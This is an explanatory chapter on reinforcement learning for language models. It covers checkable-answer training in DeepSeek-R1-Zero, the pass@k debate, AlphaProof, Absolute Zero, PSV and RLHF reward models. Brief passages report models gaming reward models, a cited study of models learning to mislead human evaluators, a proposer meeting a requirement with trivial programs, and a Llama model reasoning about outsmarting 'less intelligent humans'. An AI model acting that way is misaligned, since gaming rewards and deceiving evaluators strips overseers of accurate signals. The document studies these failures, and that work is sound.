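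The last row of the table, where a share of zero stays zero, applies only to a model that copies exactly. Networks that give some probability to unseen outputs sometimes produce something new. Most of these new outputs are no better than the coloured jackrabbits, and without a judge the errors build up. With a judge, one useful new output is enough to start from, as long as the judge recognises it. AlphaGo Zero deliberately added noise to its search to produce such outputs.

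## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a language model trained on checkable answers

When a mathematics problem has a numerical answer, a short program can check a solution by comparing its final line with the known answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned from millions of these checks. During this stage of training, DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions to copy.

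The method has a simpler ancestor, the Self-Taught Reasoner. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model to solve many problems step by step, kept every solution that ended in the right answer, and discarded the rest. Where the model failed, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They trained the model on both sets of solutions and repeated the process.

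A filter like this needs some good outputs to start from. Zelikman and colleagues found that the first round works only if the model already does better than chance. GPT-2 couldn't get started even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions caused a different problem. A model that guesses is right half the time, and its bad reasoning then passes because the filter checks the answer exactly but not the steps before it.

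### Rewards for one group of answers

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. Developers usually then train such a model on worked solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that they skipped this step because they suspected human solutions would restrict what the model tried. Human solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that a learner would need.

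DeepSeek's reasoning problems for reinforcement learning include 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. An accuracy reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, checked against a reference answer or, for programs, a set of tests. A format reward, weighted equally, goes to answers that put the reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It also avoided reward models for these problems because it had found that a language model learns to exploit them in long training runs.

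For each question, the model writes 16 answers at temperature 1. Training then compares each answer's reward r_i with the rewards of the whole group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

A_i is the group-relative advantage, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 follow the format. The format reward then adds the same amount to every answer's reward, so it cancels out. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

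| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training raises the probability of every token in an answer if the answer's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A cap limits how much one update can change these probabilities. A small penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

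In the top and bottom rows, all 16 answers are wrong or all are right, so every answer's reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 times in about 85% of groups. But when it gets one answer right, that answer receives a very large advantage.

### What the training achieved

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each step and 16 answers to each question, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over the whole run. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. The model's average accuracy with a single answer rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January version of the paper, and to 77.9% according to the later version, published in Nature.

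Extra training may explain the difference. The later version reports a jump in accuracy after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. But some other scores, including those for programming contests, are identical in both versions, which would be odd if the later figures came from a model that had trained for longer.

Both figures are above the average score of the human entrants, so the model improved beyond the average contributor, but some entrants get every AIME question right. A majority vote among the model's answers raised its score to 86.7%, presumably by removing scattered errors, as a low temperature did for ChessFormer.

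The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. The model increasingly reviewed its own steps and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Training did not directly reward any of these changes. It did not reward readable text either, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument.

DeepSeek added more stages of training to fix such problems in its finished product, R1. It began with a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, which human annotators and another language model rewrote in a more natural style. Training the original base model to imitate these examples seems to have been enough to raise its AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. Guo and colleagues present this as a loss compared with R1-Zero's 77.9% and blame the small number of examples. But such a large gain from a few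 thousand demonstrations suggests that the base model already had most of the necessary mathematics and needed to learn how to use it at length.

### Compared with AlphaGo Zero

The "Zero" in the two names means different things. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, while R1-Zero went without worked solutions only in its last stage of training. R1-Zero could hardly have started from random weights, because random text almost never contains a right answer, whereas even a random game of Go has a winner. If a model picked each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts on average.

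Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including examples of reasoning, which lets the base model produce plausible candidates for reinforcement learning to choose from. Some web pages in the data also contained answers by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned indirectly from those models.

R1-Zero also depended on other people's problems and answers. The rules of Go can score any game, but R1-Zero's checker can score an answer only if DeepSeek already has the correct one or a suitable set of tests. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's opponent, the problems don't get harder as the model improves. A fixed problem that the model has mastered produces 16 right answers and drops out of the training. (Later systems have tried to write their own problems.)

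AlphaGo Zero searched before every move, but R1-Zero does no tree search. It writes 16 complete answers to each question separately, and the training algorithm compares them afterwards. The closest it comes to lookahead is within a single answer, when it tries an approach, reaches a contradiction and goes back. AlphaGo Zero's PUCT formula directs the search back to neglected moves, but R1-Zero has nothing that makes it return to a neglected approach.

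Without search, it is much harder to work out which steps in an answer helped. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model spends 3,000 tokens on a mistaken approach and then recovers to answer correctly, training makes the mistaken approach more likely too. Training can separate useful steps from useless ones only by averaging over many answers. Jang contrasted this inefficient way of learning from winners with AlphaGo Zero.

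R1-Zero received 5.3 million right-or-wrong results, about as many as the wins and losses AlphaGo Zero received. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it had no search to provide a training target for every step.

A value network could in principle divide the credit among the parts of an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting the result partway through is especially difficult for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. A value network would also be a second network of about the same size as the model, which the group average doesn't need.

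### Better odds or new abilities?

R1-Zero's gains could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems the base model solved only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and a large k shows how many problems a model can solve given many attempts.

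Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model usually solves both, and its pass@128 is 96%, while the trained model's is 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many tests. They compared public models with up to 32 billion parameters before and after training with checkable rewards, on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about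 nine points at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model that tries often enough may reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check whether this explained the result, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The base model had solved 25 that it usually got wrong, and at least one of its solutions was sound for 24 of them, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. The programming results showed the same crossover, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

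They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, so those solutions were not unusual by its standards. This part of the evidence is limited because it comes from 16 solutions to each of two problems. Some narrowing is a loss of variety, as in the original AlphaGo's reinforcement-trained policy. But raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's did not close the gap.

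By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's written solutions beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply new ways of reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning, as then practised, favoured those the base model could already produce. They leave open whether much more training would change this, and they did not compare R1-Zero with its base model, which is far larger than the models they tested.

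Later experiments have often supported them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But it already got them right 23.5% of the time, so the test was unlikely to reveal a new ability.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points, while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. But 0.667 and 0.633 could mean 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

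### Longer training

The main early reply to Yue and colleagues was ProRL, which continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did badly, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters. A separate NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes training a model with only 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 hours of processor time. Its accuracy rose by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains were measured at k = 1, so they don't settle the dispute, and the model had already learned from R1's solutions before NVIDIA began. They do show that a run that seems to have levelled off may still improve, since NVIDIA got past several plateaus by updating the reference copy that training keeps the model close to.

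*Ring-Zero* (2026) applied R1-Zero's kind of training to a model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, pass@1024 rose along with pass@1, then levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. The paper interprets this as a period of expansion followed by one of sharpening, in which the model becomes more reliable within a fixed range. But it also describes the reasoning patterns that appeared early on as "dormant during pretraining", which supports part of Yue and colleagues' case.

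*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. However, the model lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains.

The gains are probably smaller than they look. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were missed by chance, and the untrained model would have solved a few of them if tested again. The losses may be easier to prevent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a method that protects the model's ability to solve problems the base model solves only sometimes. Most of the method's advantage comes from preserving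 this ability, and it doesn't extend what the base model can solve.

### Combining old skills

No pass@k test can prove that an answer was absent from the base model, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. The more important question is whether the model would produce the answer in a practical number of samples. Training can change that even if the answer uses only steps the base model could already produce.

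Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. Sharpening the single steps therefore gives the model a new ability to solve whole problems. But it has to practise those steps on shorter problems, because a group of 16 attempts at the 20-step problem would almost never contain a right answer.

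Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained a language model with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's skill carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to arrangements of operations it had not seen. It mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable when the complicated part came last, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

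*Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems in pairs, so that the answer to the first became part of the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% when the same model was trained on single problems. At 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

But models can't always combine the skills they learn. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills and still failed on problems that required two of them. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills, but practicing those skills separately was not always enough for the combined tasks.

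*Select and Improve* (2026) shows how much the starting point can matter. Its model learned to solve short algebra problems, then was trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. It improved substantially if it had earlier imitated some solutions to chains of two, but didn't improve if it had seen no chains, even though it had every separate skill. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. The two experiments used different tasks, and neither result necessarily holds for a large model whose pretraining text is full of multi-step arguments.

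The clearest case of a new ability also comes from an artificial task. *RL Grokking Recipe* used families of problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies, and training in stages took a model to a perfect score on one family.

In late 2026, researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain at pass@1 comes with a loss at pass@k, while *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes getting past the base model by training on problems in a planned order. Their evidence conflicts less than their titles do. Ordinary training mostly raises the odds of answers the model could already produce, and often loses some rare ones. Longer or better-ordered training can enable a model to solve new problems, particularly ones that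 combine familiar steps. Outside artificial tasks, the measured gains of this second kind have been modest, and most come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Open problems

An unsolved mathematical problem is a stronger test of whether a system can go beyond its corpus, since the corpus can't contain the answer. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. However, one announced success doesn't show how often such a system fails.

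Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of Erdős's open problems for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved five. It solved one problem in all six attempts but each of two others in only one of three, so a single attempt can miss problems it is able to solve. The whole effort cost more than $220,000. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than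 700 proofs.

Astra's training data could not have included these proofs, because they did not exist yet. Its solutions are therefore new in a way that R1-Zero's AIME answers were not, and an exact checker confirmed them. But this doesn't show that Astra became able to find them by training with an exact checker. It was also trained on human text, and it had 476,000 mathematics papers to consult and many hours of computation. It could run Lean as it worked, so it had a judge during use, whether or not it had one in training.

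OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to separate these contributions. The training may have included worked human solutions, learned judges or problems written by other models. Epoch AI complains that the companies with the most impressive mathematical results have disclosed little even about how they ran the successful attempts. Isolating the effect of checkable rewards would require testing the version of Astra from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same tools and budget. Yue and colleagues could make that comparison because the base models they tested were public, but only OpenAI has access to Astra's base model.

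## AlphaProof, Absolute Zero and PSV: systems that also produce their own problems

In self-play, the rules of Go score every game, and an equally strong opponent keeps the games hard as the program improves. R1-Zero had a judge to score its answers, but nothing like that opponent to keep its problems hard. People had collected the problems, and R1-Zero learned nothing more from a problem once all 16 of its answers were right.

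One remedy is to discard problems as they become easy. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a language model that writes proofs in Lean and receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and −1 if it doesn't. Training excludes any problem the model has proved more than three times. This keeps the practice hard, but it leaves fewer problems as the model improves. The three systems in this section produce new problems by translating or varying human ones, or by inventing their own.

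### AlphaProof's search and its 80 million problems

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, treats a proof in Lean as a one-player game. A position is an unfinished proof, and a move is a tactic, which is a Lean command such as "use induction". The player wins when Lean confirms that nothing remains to be proved. A language model suggests tactics, and a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's explores them.

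In Go, a player needs one good move, but a tactic can split a proof into several goals that all need proving. Induction, for example, requires proving both the first case and the step from each case to the next. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on both AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof, explains that the search values such a split by its hardest goal. If the search rates one goal at 0.9 and the other at 0.2, it values the split at 0.2. Using the average, 0.55, would draw the search towards proofs with one easy goal and one hopeless one.

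According to the same notes, the model first learned from mathematics and code, including about 200,000 proofs from Mathlib, a library written by Lean's users. That is a small collection by the standards of language models, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate problem statements from English into Lean. DeepMind gave this version about a million problems, according to its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Nature Asia reports that 80 million formal statements were used in training, roughly 80 for each original problem.

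Many of these were probably mistranslations, but a mistranslated problem can still be useful for training. Suppose the translator leaves out the condition that a number is positive, which makes the statement false. It is still a definite mathematical statement, so AlphaProof can practise by trying to disprove it, and Lean checks a disproof as strictly as a proof. The translator supplies no solutions, so AlphaProof has to find its own.

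The problems ranged from easy to impossible. According to the notes, AlphaProof began with short searches and gradually lengthened them. The short searches solved only the easy problems but wasted little time on the others. AlphaProof then trained on each verified proof, which let it solve harder problems.

### Practising on variants of one problem

Even a pool of 80 million problems may contain none similar enough to a new, very difficult problem to help solve it. If every attempt at that problem fails, AlphaProof has no proof to learn from. In *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) address this with what they call test-time reinforcement learning. AlphaProof generates millions of variants of the target problem and trains on them while trying to solve the original.

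Rute (2024), summarising an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on the Lean community's forum, gives examples of variants. If a problem concerns all numbers, the system might first try to prove the statement for even numbers, for rational numbers or for numbers below some limit. A proof for even numbers may use a tactic that also works in general, and training on that proof makes the model more likely to try the tactic. The variants thus partly serve the same purpose as an equal opponent, because the system should be able to prove at least some of them.

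DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six problems for school students. It solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians, both former IMO gold medallists, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. A gold medal required 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

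The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. The computers solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days over the others. People also translated the six problems into formal language by hand. In training, a mistranslation just gives the system a different exercise, but in the contest, solving a mistranslated problem would have scored no points.

AlphaProof's score was far above the average contestant's, so the result goes beyond human data in the first of the three senses set out at the start. It doesn't show that AlphaProof was better than the best contestants, many of whom would presumably also have scored higher if given three days. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the variants, because AlphaProof had human-written proofs, weeks of earlier training and a very large search as well.

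### Absolute Zero: one model in two roles

AlphaProof still needed people to write the first million problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does without human-written problems. A single language model alternates between the roles of proposer, which invents programming problems, and solver, which answers them. A Python executor runs the programs and supplies the correct answers.

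Each problem consists of a program, an input and the output the program produces from it. The solver sees some of these and has to work out the rest. In a deduction task, it predicts the output from the program and the input. In an abduction task, it finds an input that makes the program produce a given output. In an induction task, it writes the program from some input-output pairs and a short hint. Python then tests that program on pairs the solver hasn't seen.

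Suppose the proposer writes a program that multiplies two whole numbers, and chooses 53 and 59 as the input. Python runs it and returns 3,127. If the solver gets only the program and the output, it has to factor 3,127. Yudkowsky's list of primes had the same asymmetry, which here allows a model to set a problem that it can't yet solve and still mark the answer. (Python accepts any input that gives 3,127, so a lazy solver could answer "1 and 3,127". The proposer would have to write a program that rules this out.)

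The improvement comes from much the same source as in Go. Python applies the rules of a programming language to programs that may be new, and each run gives the model a fact it might not have been able to predict.

A Go opponent plays under the same rules as the learner and wins only by playing better. A proposer could instead fill the training with problems that are impossible or trivial. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the solver try each problem several times. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

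1 − r, if r is above 0 and below 1
0, if r is 0 or 1

Absolute Zero describes its proposer reward as favouring problems of moderate difficulty. The formula itself gives the highest reward to a problem that the solver gets right in just one of its attempts. But a problem with a very low chance of success usually produces no right answer, and then the proposer gets nothing. With eight independent attempts and a chance p of success on each, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^8.

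| Solver's chance per attempt | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

The proposer's expected reward is highest when the solver has about a 26% chance of success on each attempt. The proposer therefore has an incentive to set problems somewhat harder than an even match in Go, where each player wins half the time. With more attempts per problem, the reward would peak at a lower chance of success.

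### The gains, and what "zero data" leaves out

Zhao and colleagues' best-known result started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training raised its average on three programming tests from 56.6% to 61.6%, and on six mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the training problems were all about programs. The mean of the two averages was 1.8 points higher than that of the best similar model trained on human problems.

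That comparison favors all-round performance. In mathematics alone, three of the four models trained on human mathematics problems did better, and one of them reached 45.8%. Some of the tests are also small. The score on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, which is an increase from two problems out of 30 to six.

The same training on self-made problems raised the combined average of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8% to 46.8%. That is about the level ordinary training reaches, since Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which its developers had trained to follow requests, scored 46.7%. All these scores come from one answer per problem, so they can't show whether the model gained new abilities.

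The "zero" refers to the problems and solutions used in this last stage of training. Qwen had already learned from a lot of human text and code, and its coding version solved 80.5% of the problems in one of the programming tests before Absolute Zero began. Zhao and colleagues supplied a single example program, which returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it. Like R1-Zero, though, it could hardly have started from random weights. People also devised the three kinds of task, wrote the instructions asking for challenging problems, and built Python.

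The gain also depended on the starting model. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for a 14-billion one. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from a set of human problems.

The proposer's reward adapts the problems to the solver, but about 80% of the gain remained without it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model by training only the solver and letting the proposer invent problems without a reward, and the combined score fell by 1.4 points. The score fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer earlier problems along with an instruction to write something different, so variety apparently mattered more than a precise match in difficulty.

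### Propose, Solve, Verify: proofs instead of tests

Programmers usually check a program by running it on a few test cases. If the task is to recognise prime numbers and the only test is the number 3, a program that answers "yes" only to 3 passes. A model that trains on its own passing programs may learn such tricks, and the next round of training builds on them.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (PSV; Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tests with mathematical proof. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs a program must accept and what has to be true of its output. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the specification requires that the list isn't empty, that no number in it is larger than the result, and that the result is in the list. The solver writes a program in the language Rust, along with the hints needed to prove it correct. A tool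 called Verus then tries to prove that the program meets the specification for every permitted input.

PSV begins with specifications derived from human-written problems, 274 in one experiment. The solver tries each one ten times. The system keeps at most one verified program per problem and trains the original model on this collection. The proposer then receives twelve problems, labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to how often the solver succeeded, and writes new problems at each of the four levels. The solver tries the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. The proposer is not trained and adapts only because its examples and their labels change.

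Barring bugs in the tool, Verus doesn't accept incorrect programs, but it sometimes rejects correct ones because it can't find a proof. Wilf and colleagues therefore train only on the programs it accepts. A method that also made rejected programs less likely would sometimes penalize correct ones.

The PSV experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters, and the main one took about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved with a single attempt. Training started from the 274 problems in Dafny2Verus, and the model had not trained on the other two sets, MBPP and HumanEval.

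| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PSV | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
| PSV without difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| PSV with the same examples every time | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| PSV without checking the solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Checked solutions, no new problems | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Prompting only (AlphaVerus) | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |

The judge and the new problems each help little without the other. On Dafny2Verus, training on checked solutions to the old problems gives 34.5%, and training on unchecked solutions to old and new problems gives 31.8%. Training on checked solutions to both old and new problems gives 65.6%. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing separately the effects of the judge and the new problems, both of which self-play supplies in Go.

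As in Absolute Zero, variety mattered more on average than difficulty. The labels gave the proposer only loose control over difficulty. The solver succeeded in 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard, and the two groups overlapped a great deal. Changing the examples in each prompt raised the share of distinct problems from 29% to 45%, so more than half of the full system's problems were still duplicates.

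Wilf and colleagues' headline result is that PSV solved up to 9.6 times as many problems as other methods. That figure comes from a version trained on the specifications in the MBPP test, though not on any human solutions. It solved 36.8% of the problems, while training without new problems solved only 3.8%. But prompting alone solved 6.5%, so the 9.6 figure compares PSV with a method that had made the model worse. Rute's earlier doubt about another prover also applies here. If a system repeatedly tries the test problems during training, its final score partly measures those attempts. That hardly matters to someone who just wants a verified program, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the system will do on a new problem.

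### More problems and more rounds

Writing more problems in each round helped when the system trained on the test's own specifications. Going from 4,000 to 32,000 problems per round raised the score on Dafny2Verus from 59.5% to 74.3%, about five points for each doubling. On MBPP, going from 1,000 to 32,000 raised the score from 22.3% to 44.3%.

Dividing the problems among several rounds had a larger effect. With 1,000 new problems, the model reached 21.0% on Dafny2Verus when it wrote them all in one round and 42.3% when it wrote 200 in each of five rounds. Writing 4,000 problems in a single round gave only 28.0%. A proposer can write more useful problems when it is given information about what is difficult for the current solver, and a better solver finds solutions that its predecessor missed. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the solver retries the whole collection every round,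 so five rounds use more computation than one.

PSV had mixed results on sets it had not trained on. With eight times as many new problems, its MBPP score rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, while its HumanEval score went from 14.4% to 14.3%. In an earlier experiment, practice on Dafny2Verus also transferred poorly to HumanEval. The proposer works from examples derived from the starting set, and it can evidently keep producing similar problems without covering what another test requires.

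### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A formal checker can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether the statement matches what its writer meant. Suppose the specification for finding the largest number in a list omits the condition that the result must be in the list. Verus would then correctly accept a program that ignores the list and always returns the largest number the computer can store.

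Small details of a formal language can have the same effect. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a translator who overlooks this can turn a difficult problem into an easy or false one. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an audit of miniF2F-Lean, a set of formal problems used to test provers, in which Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh found systematic differences between the Lean statements and the English originals. A prover can therefore get credit for solving a problem in such a set when it has validly proved a different one.

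A checker also can't determine whether a statement is worth proving. Whether the 400th digit of 7^900 is even is a definite question, and a model may well find it hard, but the answer is of no use to anyone. Absolute Zero rewards its proposer for difficulty, and PSV prompts its proposer for difficult problems, so both could fill their training with such questions. People chose the IMO problems and the Erdős problems partly because they thought them interesting. This issue doesn't arise in Go, because the aim is always to win the game.

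These rewards also don't depend on how the solver reaches its answer. During Absolute Zero training, the Llama model once wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart" groups of machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that such training still needs human oversight.

### Trivial problems and plateaus

Zhao and colleagues also report three changes that didn't work. To make problems harder over time, they asked the proposer to build new programs out of earlier ones. Given an earlier program g, it often wrote one that only returned g(x), which met the requirement without adding difficulty. When they drew the proposer's examples mainly from recent problems instead of evenly from all of them, they saw signs of collapse. Extra rewards for complexity or variety made no significant difference.

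The quality of the starting problems mattered less than one might expect. In one run, Zhao and colleagues started with human-written programming problems from the website LeetCode. The model did better on programming tests at first, but it levelled off at roughly the same score as the usual version and did worse at mathematics. On tasks like those it trained on, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger models were still improving.

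These runs are too short to show how far the larger models could go. PSV's comparison stopped at five rounds, whereas R1-Zero trained for more than 10,000 steps. A loop that works well for 200 steps might keep working for thousands, or the proposer might soon stop producing usefully varied problems.

The strongest results in competition mathematics have since surpassed AlphaProof's silver medal, and not all of them used formal proof. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, and that MiniMax's own M3 model passed the gold threshold on the problems from that contest and the 2026 USA olympiad. MiniMax trained M3 with a language model as the verifier, which can assess proofs that haven't been translated into Lean but can also accept wrong ones.

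## Language models scored by a learned judge or by themselves

No program can check a joke the way Lean checks a proof. In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, illustrated this problem with an imaginary AlphaGo that learned the way chatbots do. In his version, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back*, people would compare pairs of Go positions and pick the one they preferred. A neural network would learn to predict their choices from about 100,000 such comparisons, and AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions that the network scored highly, regardless of who won the game.

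The network in this thought experiment is a reward model. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is usually the last stage in training a chatbot. Karpathy calls the reward model a "vibe check". A Go position can look good to people and still be lost, so he expected the method to work badly in Go.

### How a generator exploits a reward model

A reward model gives every answer a score r. In the usual version, which bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

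P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If a reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, people should prefer A 73% of the time, and if the lead is two points, 88%. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with answers instead of players. But a Go program's Elo rating is calculated from games it has played, while a reward model has to estimate scores for answers that nobody has compared with others.

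Some of those estimates will be badly wrong. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score. If the generator writes a single answer, it will almost never be one of these. If it writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a worthless one about 1% of the time. With 10,000 answers, that rises to 63%. The reward model's errors are rare at the start only because the generator rarely writes the answers that trigger them. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because each time a worthless answer gets a high score, training makes similar answers more likely.

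The programmer Simon Willison quotes Karpathy as saying that you can't run RLHF for long, because the model quickly learns to game the reward model. Earlier studies cited in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The results of finished games corrected AlphaGo Zero's value v. To correct a reward model, a company can ask people to compare the new answers that exploit it. This is slow and works only if people notice the flaw. Zhou also cites an experiment in which models learned through RLHF to mislead the human evaluators.

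Part of Karpathy's argument is out of date. In the passage that Willison quotes, he said that nobody had convincingly achieved "production-grade actual RL" on a language model in an open domain. R1-Zero and its successors have since shown that reinforcement learning works at scale in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. These are not open domains, though, and Karpathy's examples of tasks without an objective reward included summarising an article and telling a joke. (Another of his examples, rewriting Java code in Python, is easier, since a program can run both versions and compare the results.)

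### Is judging easier than writing?

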